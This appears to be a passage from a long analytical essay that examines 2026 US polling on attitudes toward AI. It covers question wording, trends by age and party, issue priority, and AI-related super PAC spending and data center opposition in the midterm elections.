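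Both polls asked about the job market as a whole, and their definitions of "young" are nearly the same, but Quinnipiac's interviewers call random telephone numbers, whereas YouGov's respondents fill in a form online. Opinion could also have changed in the two months between the polls, but young people would have had to become much more hopeful during a spring of booed commencement speeches. It seems more likely that at least one sample of young people was unusual. The CBS result concerns the national job market, so it does not refute the finding about family jobs, but it is a reason to be cautious about conclusions drawn from one subgroup.

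### Does worry about jobs explain the results?

The May poll allows one direct test of the job explanation, although it concerns pessimism about AI rather than views on its pace. YouGov reports that 74% of people who were very worried about jobs were pessimistic about AI's long-term impact, compared with 48% of those who were somewhat or slightly worried and 35% of those who were not worried at all. These differences are far too large to be due to chance.

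Weighting each figure by the size of its group gives back the overall result:

0.25 × 74% + 0.51 × 48% + 0.24 × 35% = 51%

If everyone answered like the people who aren't worried about jobs, pessimism would fall from 51% to 35%, leaving about two-thirds of it in place.

This calculation may overstate how much job worries explain, because it treats the whole difference between the groups as an effect of worry. The influence could run the other way, since someone who already thinks AI will be bad for society has a reason to expect it to be bad for their family's jobs. A bleak general outlook might also make people pessimistic about AI's effects on both jobs and society. In the same poll, 59% said the economy was getting worse and 67% said things in the country were out of control.

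The order of the questions may also have strengthened the link. YouGov asked about AI's impact on society right after respondents rated their worry about jobs. Some probably still had jobs in mind, and some will have wanted to give consistent answers.

By the same arithmetic, doubts about who will benefit play an even larger role. Among people who thought shared gains were unlikely, 69% were pessimistic. Since the overall figure was 51%, only about 19% of those who thought shared gains were likely must have been pessimistic. If everyone thought shared gains were likely, pessimism would fall by 32 points, twice as far as in the calculation about jobs.

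The calculation mainly shows how easily a writer can use a correlation in one poll to support whichever cause they have in mind. Believing that AI will bring gains for everyone is already close to being optimistic about it, so the question about gains partly measures optimism itself. The result therefore doesn't show that inequality matters twice as much as employment. Nor can the 16 points and the 32 points be added, since many people who are worried about jobs also doubt that they will share in the gains.

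To learn more about whether job worries cause pessimism about AI, a pollster could interview the same people several times and see whether those who become more worried about jobs later turn pessimistic. The pollster could also run an experiment, showing news of layoffs to a random half of respondents before asking about the pace of AI. The May poll did neither, and YouGov's account does not break down the pace answers by job worry.

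In the topline, 49% of respondents were only slightly worried or not worried at all about their family's jobs, so at least 20% of all respondents must have held that view and also said "too fast". Serious worry about their family's jobs therefore cannot explain the answer given by at least a quarter of the 71%.

The published questions don't cover electricity bills or data centers, the other causes named in the coverage, though YouGov left two questions out of the topline. The job question measures worry that AI will replace workers, so it doesn't show whether respondents had been laid off or knew someone who had. When YouGov asked respondents to choose their most important issue from a list of 15, 31% chose inflation and prices, but AI was not on the list. Someone angry about an electricity bill would probably have chosen inflation, and couldn't have indicated whether AI had anything to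 do with it. The later poll did include data centers, and most respondents opposed having them in their own communities.

### What people may mean by "too fast"

Some of the 71% may have said AI is moving too fast because its speed surprised them. Quinnipiac University measured surprise separately, and 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. But surprise and disapproval varied differently with age. Generation Z and the baby boomers were equally likely to be surprised, at 54%, and people born before 1946 were the least likely, at 42%. In YouGov's poll, the oldest adults were the most likely to disapprove of the pace.

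People who said "too fast" may also have meant that AI is moving faster than the law. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% said the government had done too little. Some people who want more regulation think well of the technology. The Brighter Side's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports that 43% of the small group in the Annenberg survey who expected AI's effects to be very positive still wanted more regulation. Among people who expected equal amounts of good and harm, 57% thought the government had done too little.

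Many respondents might simply want companies to take more care. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) describes a 2025 Harris poll that asked people to choose between developing AI slowly and getting it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, and developing it quickly, even if that meant making mistakes. The slower option won by 77% to 23%. The wording favored that option by tying slowness to getting things right, which few people oppose. The question also offered no answer for people who wanted fast development without the mistakes or who had no opinion.

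Some of the 71% are certainly afraid, which is the reading closest to the Axios headline, but the most extreme fear is much less common than the wish for a slower pace. In the poll of May 29–June 1, 65% of respondents said AI was advancing too quickly, while 22% agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. At least about two-thirds of the 65% therefore did not agree with that prediction.

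Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) recorded 1,087 adults describing their concerns in their own words in March and April. The largest group, 33%, was "concerned but mixed", and the most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) interprets much of the unease as being about who is in charge. In the polling it describes, voters worried most about whether they could trust AI models to be reliable, then about job losses.

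In the second half of April, YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask 1,184 Americans what they would tell the leaders of the biggest AI companies. They most often raised AI's usefulness in everyday life, which came up in 63% of the interviews. Jobs and the economy came up in 29%, long-term dangers to humanity in 20%, regulation and power in 19%, and the environment and local communities, a theme that included energy use, in 12%. YouGov warns that the participants do not represent the country. They had agreed to chat with an AI about AI, so they were probably friendlier to it than most people.

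## Whether American opinion of AI has turned

Whatever people meant by "too fast", the 71% records what they thought over three days in May. Only polls that repeat a question, answer choices included, can show whether the figure used to be lower, as the word "wave" implies, and any change has to be larger than chance would produce. If two polls have margins of error m₁ and m₂, the margin for the change between them is

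√(m₁² + m₂²)

YouGov's surveys devoted to AI have margins of error of about 4 points, so a difference of less than about 6 points between two of them could be due to chance.

Several pollsters have repeated their questions about AI. The largest lasting shift they found came between 2022 and 2023, well before anyone wrote about a hate wave. The measured change since then depends on the pollster and the starting date.

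### The YouGov series behind the headline

Axios wrote that negative views of AI in YouGov's polling had risen from 34% three years earlier to just over 50%, but did not say which question it was citing. The most likely one is whether "the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society" will be positive or negative. YouGov has asked this of about 1,100 adult citizens at a time.

| Interviews | Negative | Positive |
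|---|---|---|
| March 18–21, 2024 | 44% | 29% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 34% | 35% |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 40% | 30% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 47% | 26% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 46% | 31% |

The 34% figure is in the column, but it is the lowest one there and dates from December 2024, about a year and a half before the Axios article. YouGov (2025) described a steady increase from then to June 2025. By April 2026 negative views had reached 46%, 12 points above the December low but only two points above the 44% in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). Chance could easily explain a two-point difference, and positive views had also risen by two points since the 2024 poll.

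The source of the "just over 50%" is less clear, since the most recent result before the article was the 46% in YouGov's *AI* (2026). Axios may have used the 51% who were pessimistic about AI's long-term impact in the May poll, as reported by YouGov (2026). If so, it combined answers to two different questions. The question about pessimism had no middle answer, while the other let respondents say the effects would be neither positive nor negative, as 17% did in April.

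A fairer comparison does show a rise in negative views. In August 2023, YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023) asked about AI's effects on society, with answers from "entirely positive" to "entirely negative", and 37% chose one of the two negative answers. YouGov (2026) found 47% in early March 2026, on what appears to be the same scale. The share with no opinion fell from 15% to about 10% in the meantime. Among people who gave an opinion, negative views rose from 44% to 52%, which is a real change but a smaller one than Axios described.

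Answers to other questions in the same surveys barely changed. YouGov lets people choose from ten words for how they feel about advances in AI. In both March 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and April 2026, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% chose "concerned", while the share choosing "skeptical" fell from 44% to 38%. In July 2023, 35% of workers were concerned that they might lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, and 36% had a similar concern in April 2026. But the share of Americans who wanted AI to be "much more regulated" rose from 34% in December 2024 to 41% in March 2025 and 48% in April 2026.

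The share of people telling YouGov that AI would have negative effects on the economy did not jump in the spring of 2026. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reported that in February, 45% expected negative effects and 17% expected positive ones. About two weeks after the Axios headline, YouGov (2026) reported 41% negative and 17% positive.

### Pew's six readings

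Pew Research Center has the longest series. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

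| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and by 13 to 16 points in every age group. Pew Research Center questioned 11,201 adults from July 31 to August 6 for the second survey, *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023). OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, so the rise coincided with the months when most Americans first heard about chatbots.

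The overall figure has stayed between 50% and 52% ever since. Pew's latest survey, which began on June 22, 2026, five weeks after the Axios article, questioned 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of ±1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). A survey that precise should have shown any large rise in concern that spring, but it didn't show one.

Feelings could have grown stronger among people who were already concerned even though the line is flat, because the question measures only whether concern outweighs excitement. A person who was uneasy in 2023 and is furious now would give the same answer both times. But 37% still said they were equally concerned and excited in 2026, so plenty of people could still have become more concerned than excited.

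The share of Americans who told Pew they expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, coincidentally the same figure as in the YouGov poll.

Use of AI was growing at the same time. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew had changed the question slightly. Familiarity evidently hasn't made people less concerned overall. In the same survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% two years earlier.

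### Larger rises at Quinnipiac and Gallup

Quinnipiac University's polls are the strongest evidence of a recent turn. In March 2026, 55% of the 1,397 adults surveyed said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share expecting more good than harm fell from 38% to 34%. On education, the share who said AI would do more harm rose from 54% to 64%. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) took the results as a sign that Americans were "increasingly turning against" AI.

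Some of the 11-point rise came from people who previously had no opinion, a group that shrank from 18% of the sample in 2025 to 11% in 2026. Among people with an opinion, the share expecting more harm than good rose eight points, from 54% (44 divided by 82) to 62% (55 divided by 89). Chance would still not easily explain that rise if the 2025 poll was about as precise as the 2026 one.

Even so, not all of Quinnipiac's figures got worse. About three-quarters of Americans trusted AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever, roughly the same share as a year earlier. The comparison also rests on only two polls, which can't show whether opinion in April 2025 was typical or unusually favorable to AI.

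Gallup's work with Bentley University suggests that American attitudes toward AI may have been unusually favorable in 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of adults think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but close to the 40% recorded in 2023. Semafor accurately presented the increase as a reversal after two years of improving attitudes. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also fell in 2026, from 31% to 27%, but was still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

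YouGov and Gallup both found a dip followed by a recovery, but at different times. YouGov's figure was lowest in December 2024 and had recovered by June 2025. Pew found no dip. If opinion of AI did soften for a while, any comparison that starts in late 2024 or early 2025, as Quinnipiac's does, will exaggerate the longer-term change.

The Algorithmic Bridge went much further, concluding from its compilation of polls that "every available measure" points in the same direction. That is too strong for opinion of AI in general. Many of the steepest rises in the compilation concern data centers, and some of the most striking numbers on AI itself come from single polls, which can't show a rise. In March 2026, for example, NBC News found that 57% of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

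The pollsters agree most closely about jobs. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% at Quinnipiac and from 73% to 79% at Gallup. Pew also found an increase, over two years. In a January 2023 YouGov poll, listed by the research project AI Impacts, 46% expected fewer jobs; in April 2026, on a slightly different question, YouGov found 64%. This is the attitude that has most clearly worsened since chatbots arrived. But it is a forecast about the economy, and YouGov's flat results on workers' own jobs show that people can become gloomier about the economy without feeling more exposed themselves. Quinnipiac's results differ on that point too, with the share of workers concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete rising from 21% to 30% in a year.

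### Young adults and Democrats

The average in Pew's polls has held steady because opposite changes in two age groups cancelled out. From 2023 to 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Young adults used to be the least concerned age group by some distance, but now only the over-65s are more concerned.

Gallup found the same change among the young. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. In another Gallup survey, of people aged 14 to 29, excitement about AI fell 14 points in a year to 22% and hopefulness fell nine points to 18%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Axios quoted the 18% in connection with the booing in Florida but left out the nine-point fall, which would have supported the word "wave" far better than the 71% did.

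Opinion of AI has turned recently among young Americans. They are also the people journalists are most likely to see booing at a graduation, which may be one reason opinion seemed to be changing across the whole country.

Democrats have also become more pessimistic about AI than Republicans, reversing the earlier pattern. In YouGov's August 2023 poll, 50% of Republicans expected AI's effects on society to be negative, compared with 29% of Democrats. The following March, with different answer choices, the figures were 53% and 35%. By May 2026, 59% of Democrats were pessimistic about AI's long-term impact, compared with 46% of Republicans. The questions differ, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but wording alone is unlikely to explain why Republicans went from about 20 points more pessimistic than Democrats to 13 points less. Pew's surveys show a shift in the same direction, with Republicans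 more concerned than Democrats from 2021 to 2024 and the two parties level by 2025.

The most obvious explanation is the change of president. Donald Trump has opposed slowing AI down, and Americans tend to judge a government's actions by whether their own party runs it. Gottfried and colleagues found that Democrats had also overtaken Republicans in doubting the government's ability to regulate AI. If this is right, part of the apparent backlash against AI is Democrats' opposition to the administration, and it could fade or switch parties after the next presidential election. The change of president less easily explains the shift among young adults, since Gallup and Pew found that their views of AI worsened faster than those of older groups under the same president.

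### Whether most Americans already wanted a slower pace in 2023

Polls from the first year of ChatGPT already found majorities in favor of slowing or pausing AI, so the 71% does not look like a new high. In a July 2023 YouGov survey of voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a group that favors stricter rules for AI, 72% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% to speed it up. YouGov polls from earlier that year found 58% to 61% in favor of a pause on AI research and 19% to 23% opposed. A survey that described the pause more neutrally found 51% in favor and 25% opposed.

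None of these questions was about pace, but the 51% to 61% support for a pause is a rough minimum for the share of Americans who would have said "too fast" in 2023. Hardly anyone would want to pause a technology they thought was moving at the right speed. Someone who thought AI was moving too fast might still oppose a pause, because it is drastic or because other countries would ignore it, so the "too fast" share was probably higher.

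In the first half of 2026, 63% of respondents to Pew and 65% to YouGov said AI was moving too fast, on questions that offered a don't-know option. Measured from that minimum, the rise since 2023 is at most about 14 points and may be zero. The minimum is uncertain because people tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes, particularly if they haven't thought about it before. Still, the 71% looks much more like a long-standing majority that news outlets had only recently noticed than a sign that a public content with AI's pace in 2023 turned against it in 2026.

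Americans wanted caution about AI before ChatGPT became famous. The Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed 4,000 Americans in January and February 2023 (GovAI, 2023). Agreement that AI needs careful management had risen by 8% since the organization's 2018 survey, which took place years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The pace question since May

The Associated Press and NORC asked about pace again in the autumn. NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of ±2.9 points (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

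The share of Americans who said AI is moving "too fast" was 71% in May and 64% in September, but the two polls can't show whether anyone changed their mind. The share satisfied with the pace was 27% in both. Almost all of the difference is in the "too slow" answer, which 2% chose in May and 8% in September. NORC asked about AI development in the United States, which may have reminded some people of the race with China. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which carries the AP's report, notes that Trump had cited that race in arguing against a slowdown. The difference may instead arise because the two panels contain different people.

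The polls differ more in their breakdowns by party and age. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points, compared with nine in YouGov's poll. The AP also reported more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and older, whereas in YouGov's poll older people were more likely to say AI was moving too fast. Both AP-NORC results fit the longer trends among Democrats and young adults, and a midterm campaign in which data centers had become an issue could have widened the party gap. But because the two polls come from different pollsters, comparing them isn't enough to confirm that the gaps widened after May.

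A third pollster, Public First, got a much lower figure in May 2026, the same month as the Economist/YouGov poll. Only 44% of the 2,035 adults it surveyed for Politico said AI was developing too quickly. AP-NORC's 64% would look like a 20-point rise in concern over the summer if charted after Public First's 44%, but a decline if charted after YouGov's 71%.

The same problem affects questions about AI's effects. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of adults expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be negative. The Annenberg Public Policy Center got 42% in February and March when it asked about the next ten years in the United States. YouGov's figure was 47% in early March, and Quinnipiac's was 55% later that month when it asked about harm in daily life. The pollsters asked about different things, offered different middle answers, and reached people in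 different ways, so the 15-point difference doesn't show that opinion worsened over those five weeks or so.

Even a single company's results can't be read as a trend if the question wording changes. In June 2025, 47% of YouGov's respondents expected AI's effects on society to be negative. Seven weeks later, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov asked whether the drawbacks for society outweighed the benefits, and 36% said they did. The later question included the option "about equal", which 20% chose, and another 19% didn't know.

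### Opinion in other countries

Axios reported that 59% of people worldwide expect more good than harm from AI. The figure comes from Stanford University's annual AI Index report, which takes it from the polling company Ipsos. Ipsos asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks.

The share of Americans who agree is well below the average. In the index's 2025 edition, which used Ipsos interviews from 2024, 39% of Americans agreed, compared with 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia. Canadians, at 40%, and the Dutch, at 36%, were about as doubtful as Americans, so the United States is one of a group of wealthy, skeptical countries.

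The trend is more surprising than the level, because the American figure had risen by four points since 2022 while Pew's measure of concern rose by 13. Four points could be chance in samples of this size. The two results are also compatible, because someone can find AI products useful and still worry about where the technology is going. But the Ipsos series gives no sign of Americans turning against AI before 2025, and it illustrates that people answer questions about products more favorably than questions about society.

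Ipsos's worldwide average gives every country the same weight, regardless of how many people live there. Ipsos also interviews online, so its samples in poorer countries are more urban, educated and connected than the general population. These are probably the people most likely to benefit from AI, which would make the contrast with America look larger than it is.

People abroad can be enthusiastic about AI products and still want the technology managed carefully. GovAI's 2023 survey also covered 9,350 people in ten European countries. In those countries, as in the United States, the share who "totally agree" that AI needs careful management had grown over the previous five years.

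## How strong the dislike is and what people do about it

Most polls measure how many people feel negative about AI, but not how strongly they feel. YouGov (2026) came closest to testing the word "hate". Between March 31 and April 2, 2026, it showed 1,099 adult citizens ten words and asked which described their feelings about advances in AI, letting them choose as many as they liked.

| Wary or negative words | Share | Positive or neutral words | Share |
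|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 54% | Curious | 31% |
| Concerned | 47% | Hopeful | 23% |
| Skeptical | 38% | Impressed | 21% |
| Scared | 23% | Excited | 16% |
| Overwhelmed | 14% | Indifferent | 11% |

The three most popular words express wariness rather than hatred. The shares add up to 278%, so people chose almost three words each on average. A cautious person could also be curious or impressed. People chose "scared", probably the strongest negative word on the list, only as often as "hopeful".

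But the list had no word for anger or hatred. Someone who loathes AI had to pick a milder word, such as "concerned", or "none of the above", which only 2% chose. So the answers are evidence that wariness is common, but not that hatred is rare.

### How many people feel strongly

The most negative answers to other questions give a rough idea of how many people feel strongly. In the same survey, 24% expected AI's effects on society to be very negative. In the Economist/YouGov poll of May 29–June 1, 16% expected AI's impact on them personally to be very negative, and 12% expected its effects on the economy to be entirely negative. By comparison, 50% had a very unfavorable opinion of Donald Trump and 49% strongly opposed the war with Iran.

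People can expect AI to do harm without hating it, and they can hate it for reasons unrelated to its effects. Still, the strongest answers about AI were at most half as common as the strongest answers about Trump. Data centers were the exception, with 43% strongly opposed to a new one in their community, close to the shares who gave the strongest answers about Trump and the war.

Many people who are uneasy about AI also expect it to make new things possible. In the poll of May 29–June 1, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, and 65% agreed that it "will open up new ways of doing things that we cannot even imagine today", so at least 30% of respondents gave both answers. Only 20% strongly agreed with the statement about new ways of doing things, though, and a person could agree with it without welcoming them.

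In March, Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that works for Democrats, surveyed 6,594 people online and found that 44% were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% were pessimistic. It also found that 57% said AI was moving too fast, so at least 16% must have said so without being pessimistic. YouGov's May poll had twice as many pessimists as optimists, but it asked about AI's impact on society. Someone may expect the technology to develop well and still doubt that society will be better off.

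### People's own lives and the country

Americans are less pessimistic about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on the economy. In the poll of May 29–June 1, 37% expected a positive effect on themselves and 35% a negative one, while 17% expected a positive effect on the economy and 41% a negative one. Only the economy question let people choose "equally positive and negative". Among people who took a side, 51% were positive about the effect on themselves and 29% about the effect on the economy, so the different answer choices don't fully explain the gap.

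YouGov has found the same pattern on many other topics. Americans tend to be more positive about their own lives than about other people's. For example, they usually say crime is worse in the country as a whole than where they live. People know their own circumstances firsthand but rely on the news for the rest, and the news covers layoffs more than it covers people keeping their jobs.

The early April survey points to another explanation. It used the same set of answers for both questions, so their results are easier to compare.

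| Expected effects of AI | On society | On own life |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 31% | 31% |
| Neither positive nor negative | 17% | 28% |
| Negative | 46% | 28% |
| Not sure | 8% | 12% |

The same share of people expected AI to have positive effects on their own lives as on society, but fewer expected harm to themselves and more expected no real difference. While 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, just 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. Much of the gap may therefore come from people who think AI will transform the country without changing much for them.

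This helps explain how the dislike can be both widespread and mild, since people have less reason to act on a harm they expect to happen to someone else. Their dislike could grow stronger if the harm reached them. Platformer argued in the summer that it had begun to reach even people who live nowhere near a data center, because AI companies were buying so many memory chips that other electronics were becoming more expensive. Apple had raised the prices of MacBooks and iPads by as much as 25%, and Microsoft was adding $100 to $150 to the price of an Xbox.

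Republicans were the most positive party about AI's effect on their own lives, with 46% expecting it to help them and 28% expecting it to hurt. Adults under 45 were also positive on balance, by 45% to 32%, while older adults leaned negative. This seems at odds with the sharp rise in concern among people under 30, but the younger group in this poll also includes people in their thirties and early forties, and the question was about people's own lives, not society.

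### Using AI while distrusting it

Most Americans use AI, which people who hated it presumably wouldn't do. In the survey from the start of April, 37% used AI tools at least once a week and 26% never did. In a second survey a few days later by YouGov (2026), the figures were 39% and 31%, and 60% had used AI to look up the answer to a question.

Many people, however, rule out some uses of AI. Only 20% ruled out using it to look something up, but 37% ruled out using it to make or edit images, 50% to get advice on a personal matter, and 69% for companionship. On this evidence, Americans object to particular uses much more than to the technology as a whole, and they object most to uses where AI would replace another person.

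Some say they would avoid AI as consumers. If a live-action film included an AI-generated character, 53% would be less interested in watching it and 6% more interested. But only 39% thought they could tell the character was AI-generated, which makes such a boycott hard to carry out. Not every non-user is boycotting AI, because some have probably never had a reason to try it.

During the election campaign, distrust of AI coexisted with plans to use it. In the same YouGov survey, 73% said publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to recommend how people should vote. A month later, the polling firm Change Research found that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026). By July, The New York Times thought these midterms might be the first American elections in which voters used AI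 in meaningful numbers, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Turn to AI Before Casting Their Ballots* (2026). The two poll results are compatible, because the same person can ask a chatbot what a candidate stands for and still object to it recommending whom to vote for.

The programmer Simon Willison's collection of posts on the backlash, *5 posts tagged “ai-backlash”* (2026), quotes Nilay Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, on why AI is unpopular even as the use of ChatGPT soars. Patel blames what he calls "software brain", the habit of treating the whole world as something to automate. He says ordinary people "do not yearn for automation" and hate AI because "it flattens them". On this view, a person can be glad of AI's help with a letter and still resent the people who want to automate everything.

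Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in August that the public's negative view of AI is "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades. He thinks people always suspect companies and governments of finding new ways to cheat them. Such distrust doesn't necessarily keep people from using AI, since they often buy from companies they don't trust. Amodei has an interest in this explanation, because critics have blamed his warnings about AI's dangers for its unpopularity. But he conceded that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world.

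A small number of people have gone much further than complaining. In May Chad Whitacre, a software developer, announced in a typewritten letter that he was leaving the technology industry to live offline, and called AI "the last straw". Students booed commencement speakers that month, and protesters turned out against data centers. A man also allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. "Hate" may be the right word for what some of these people feel, but a hostile audience or a single attack doesn't show how many others feel the same way.

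### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Issue priority is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. The May poll can't measure it for AI because AI wasn't on its list of issues.

AI has ranked low in polls that included it. At the start of June, 6% of registered voters put it among their top two issues. In an NBC News poll in October, 3% of voters called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) also reports 3%, from a TrueDot.ai survey of 1,952 registered voters in which data centers ranked 14th out of 15 issues. OpenAI, which depends on data centers, paid for that survey, but the result is hard to dismiss on that ground because NBC's figure matches it.

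The day before the election, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI, and another poll in which 72% of respondents opposed an AI data center in their community. Most people can oppose a local data center and still consider AI a low priority, because they can say they oppose one without having to weigh it against grocery prices.

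The 3% leaves out some concern because it counts only people who named data centers. A voter who feared losing a job to AI would probably have picked the economy. Reason adds that voters' main worry about data centers is higher electricity prices, which many people would have counted as part of the cost of living. It also points out that 3% is a lot more than in 2024, when hardly anyone would have named data centers.

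Exit polls appear to give a very different result. In the NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as crucial or a major factor in choosing a candidate for Congress. But voters could rate as many issues this highly as they liked, and 90% did so for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran and 73% for immigration enforcement. On average, voters gave this rating to almost four of the five issues, and AI ranked last among them. In the separate AP Voter Poll, about one in four voters called AI data centers "crucial".

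An experiment by TrueDot.ai shows how much the wording of the question matters. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in that half, 33% said data centers had influenced them. The 24-point gap is much too large to be due to chance. Many people will say an issue influenced their vote when a pollster assumes it did, but not when they can simply say no.

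A third of voters is still a large group. The 33% is probably a better estimate of how many voters data centers influenced than the 56% or the 3%. But people are poor judges of what influenced them, and the survey took place before Election Day.

### AI money in the midterms

AI companies and their investors took the public mood seriously enough to spend heavily on the midterms, mainly through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

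The money came from two main networks with opposing aims. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and its other large donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First, which is not the polling company of the same name, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Both networks supported candidates from both parties.

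Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear victory for Leading the Future.

In the general election, the competitive race that drew the most money from Leading the Future's network was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the network's other spending that autumn went to safe seats. Molly White, who covers the cryptocurrency industry's similar tactics, argues that super PACs back candidates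 who are sure to win in order to reward loyal politicians and improve their own win rates. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) calculated that candidates backed by Fairshake, the largest crypto network, won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

Most of the money in White's race-by-race results came from crypto, though the results are often quoted as a defeat for AI. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the two industries' side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, and that $74.7 million had gone to the losing side. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent in the Ohio Senate race. AI groups had spent money in six of the nine lost races.

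All nine losing candidates were Republicans, in an election that gave Democrats control of Congress. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it had spent $960,000 supporting one of the nine, Rhett Marques of Alabama, in his primary. It did better in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman, Gabe Evans, who lost to a Democrat. Republicans backed by AI money struggled whether the donors wanted more regulation or less, which suggests that the candidates' party mattered more than who funded them.

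In late October, before the midterm votes came in, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. The same month, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Whether AI moved votes

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concluded that anger over data centers helped Democrats win, and The Conversation's *Backlash against data centers helped Democrats win the midterms* (2026) called the elections "a stunning rebuke" to the AI industry. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) noted that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown ran ads calling his opponent, Jon Husted,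 "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won by about five points. A Republican campaign memo had reportedly described data centers as an anchor around Husted's neck.

But Democrats were winning almost everywhere, and voters had many other reasons to punish Trump's party. Reason, which argues that this was a data center election, admits that it would be silly to attribute the result to one issue. It also reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Its explanation is that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the issue did little to set Democrats apart. A Washington Post analysis of candidates' online posts, described in Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), supports this. Posts about data centers went from mostly positive in 2024 to heavily negative in 2026, and Republicans'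 posts were more negative than Democrats'.

The finding about advertising might also reflect where the ads ran. If Democrats used them mostly in competitive or conservative districts, those candidates would have done worse with any message. A fairer test would compare each candidate's result with the party's usual vote share in that district.

Exit polls show more directly why wide opposition need not move many votes. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one (62%, according to Lundry) but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. The issue could have tipped a close race by leading a few people to switch their vote or stay home, but it clearly didn't outweigh party loyalty for most Republicans.

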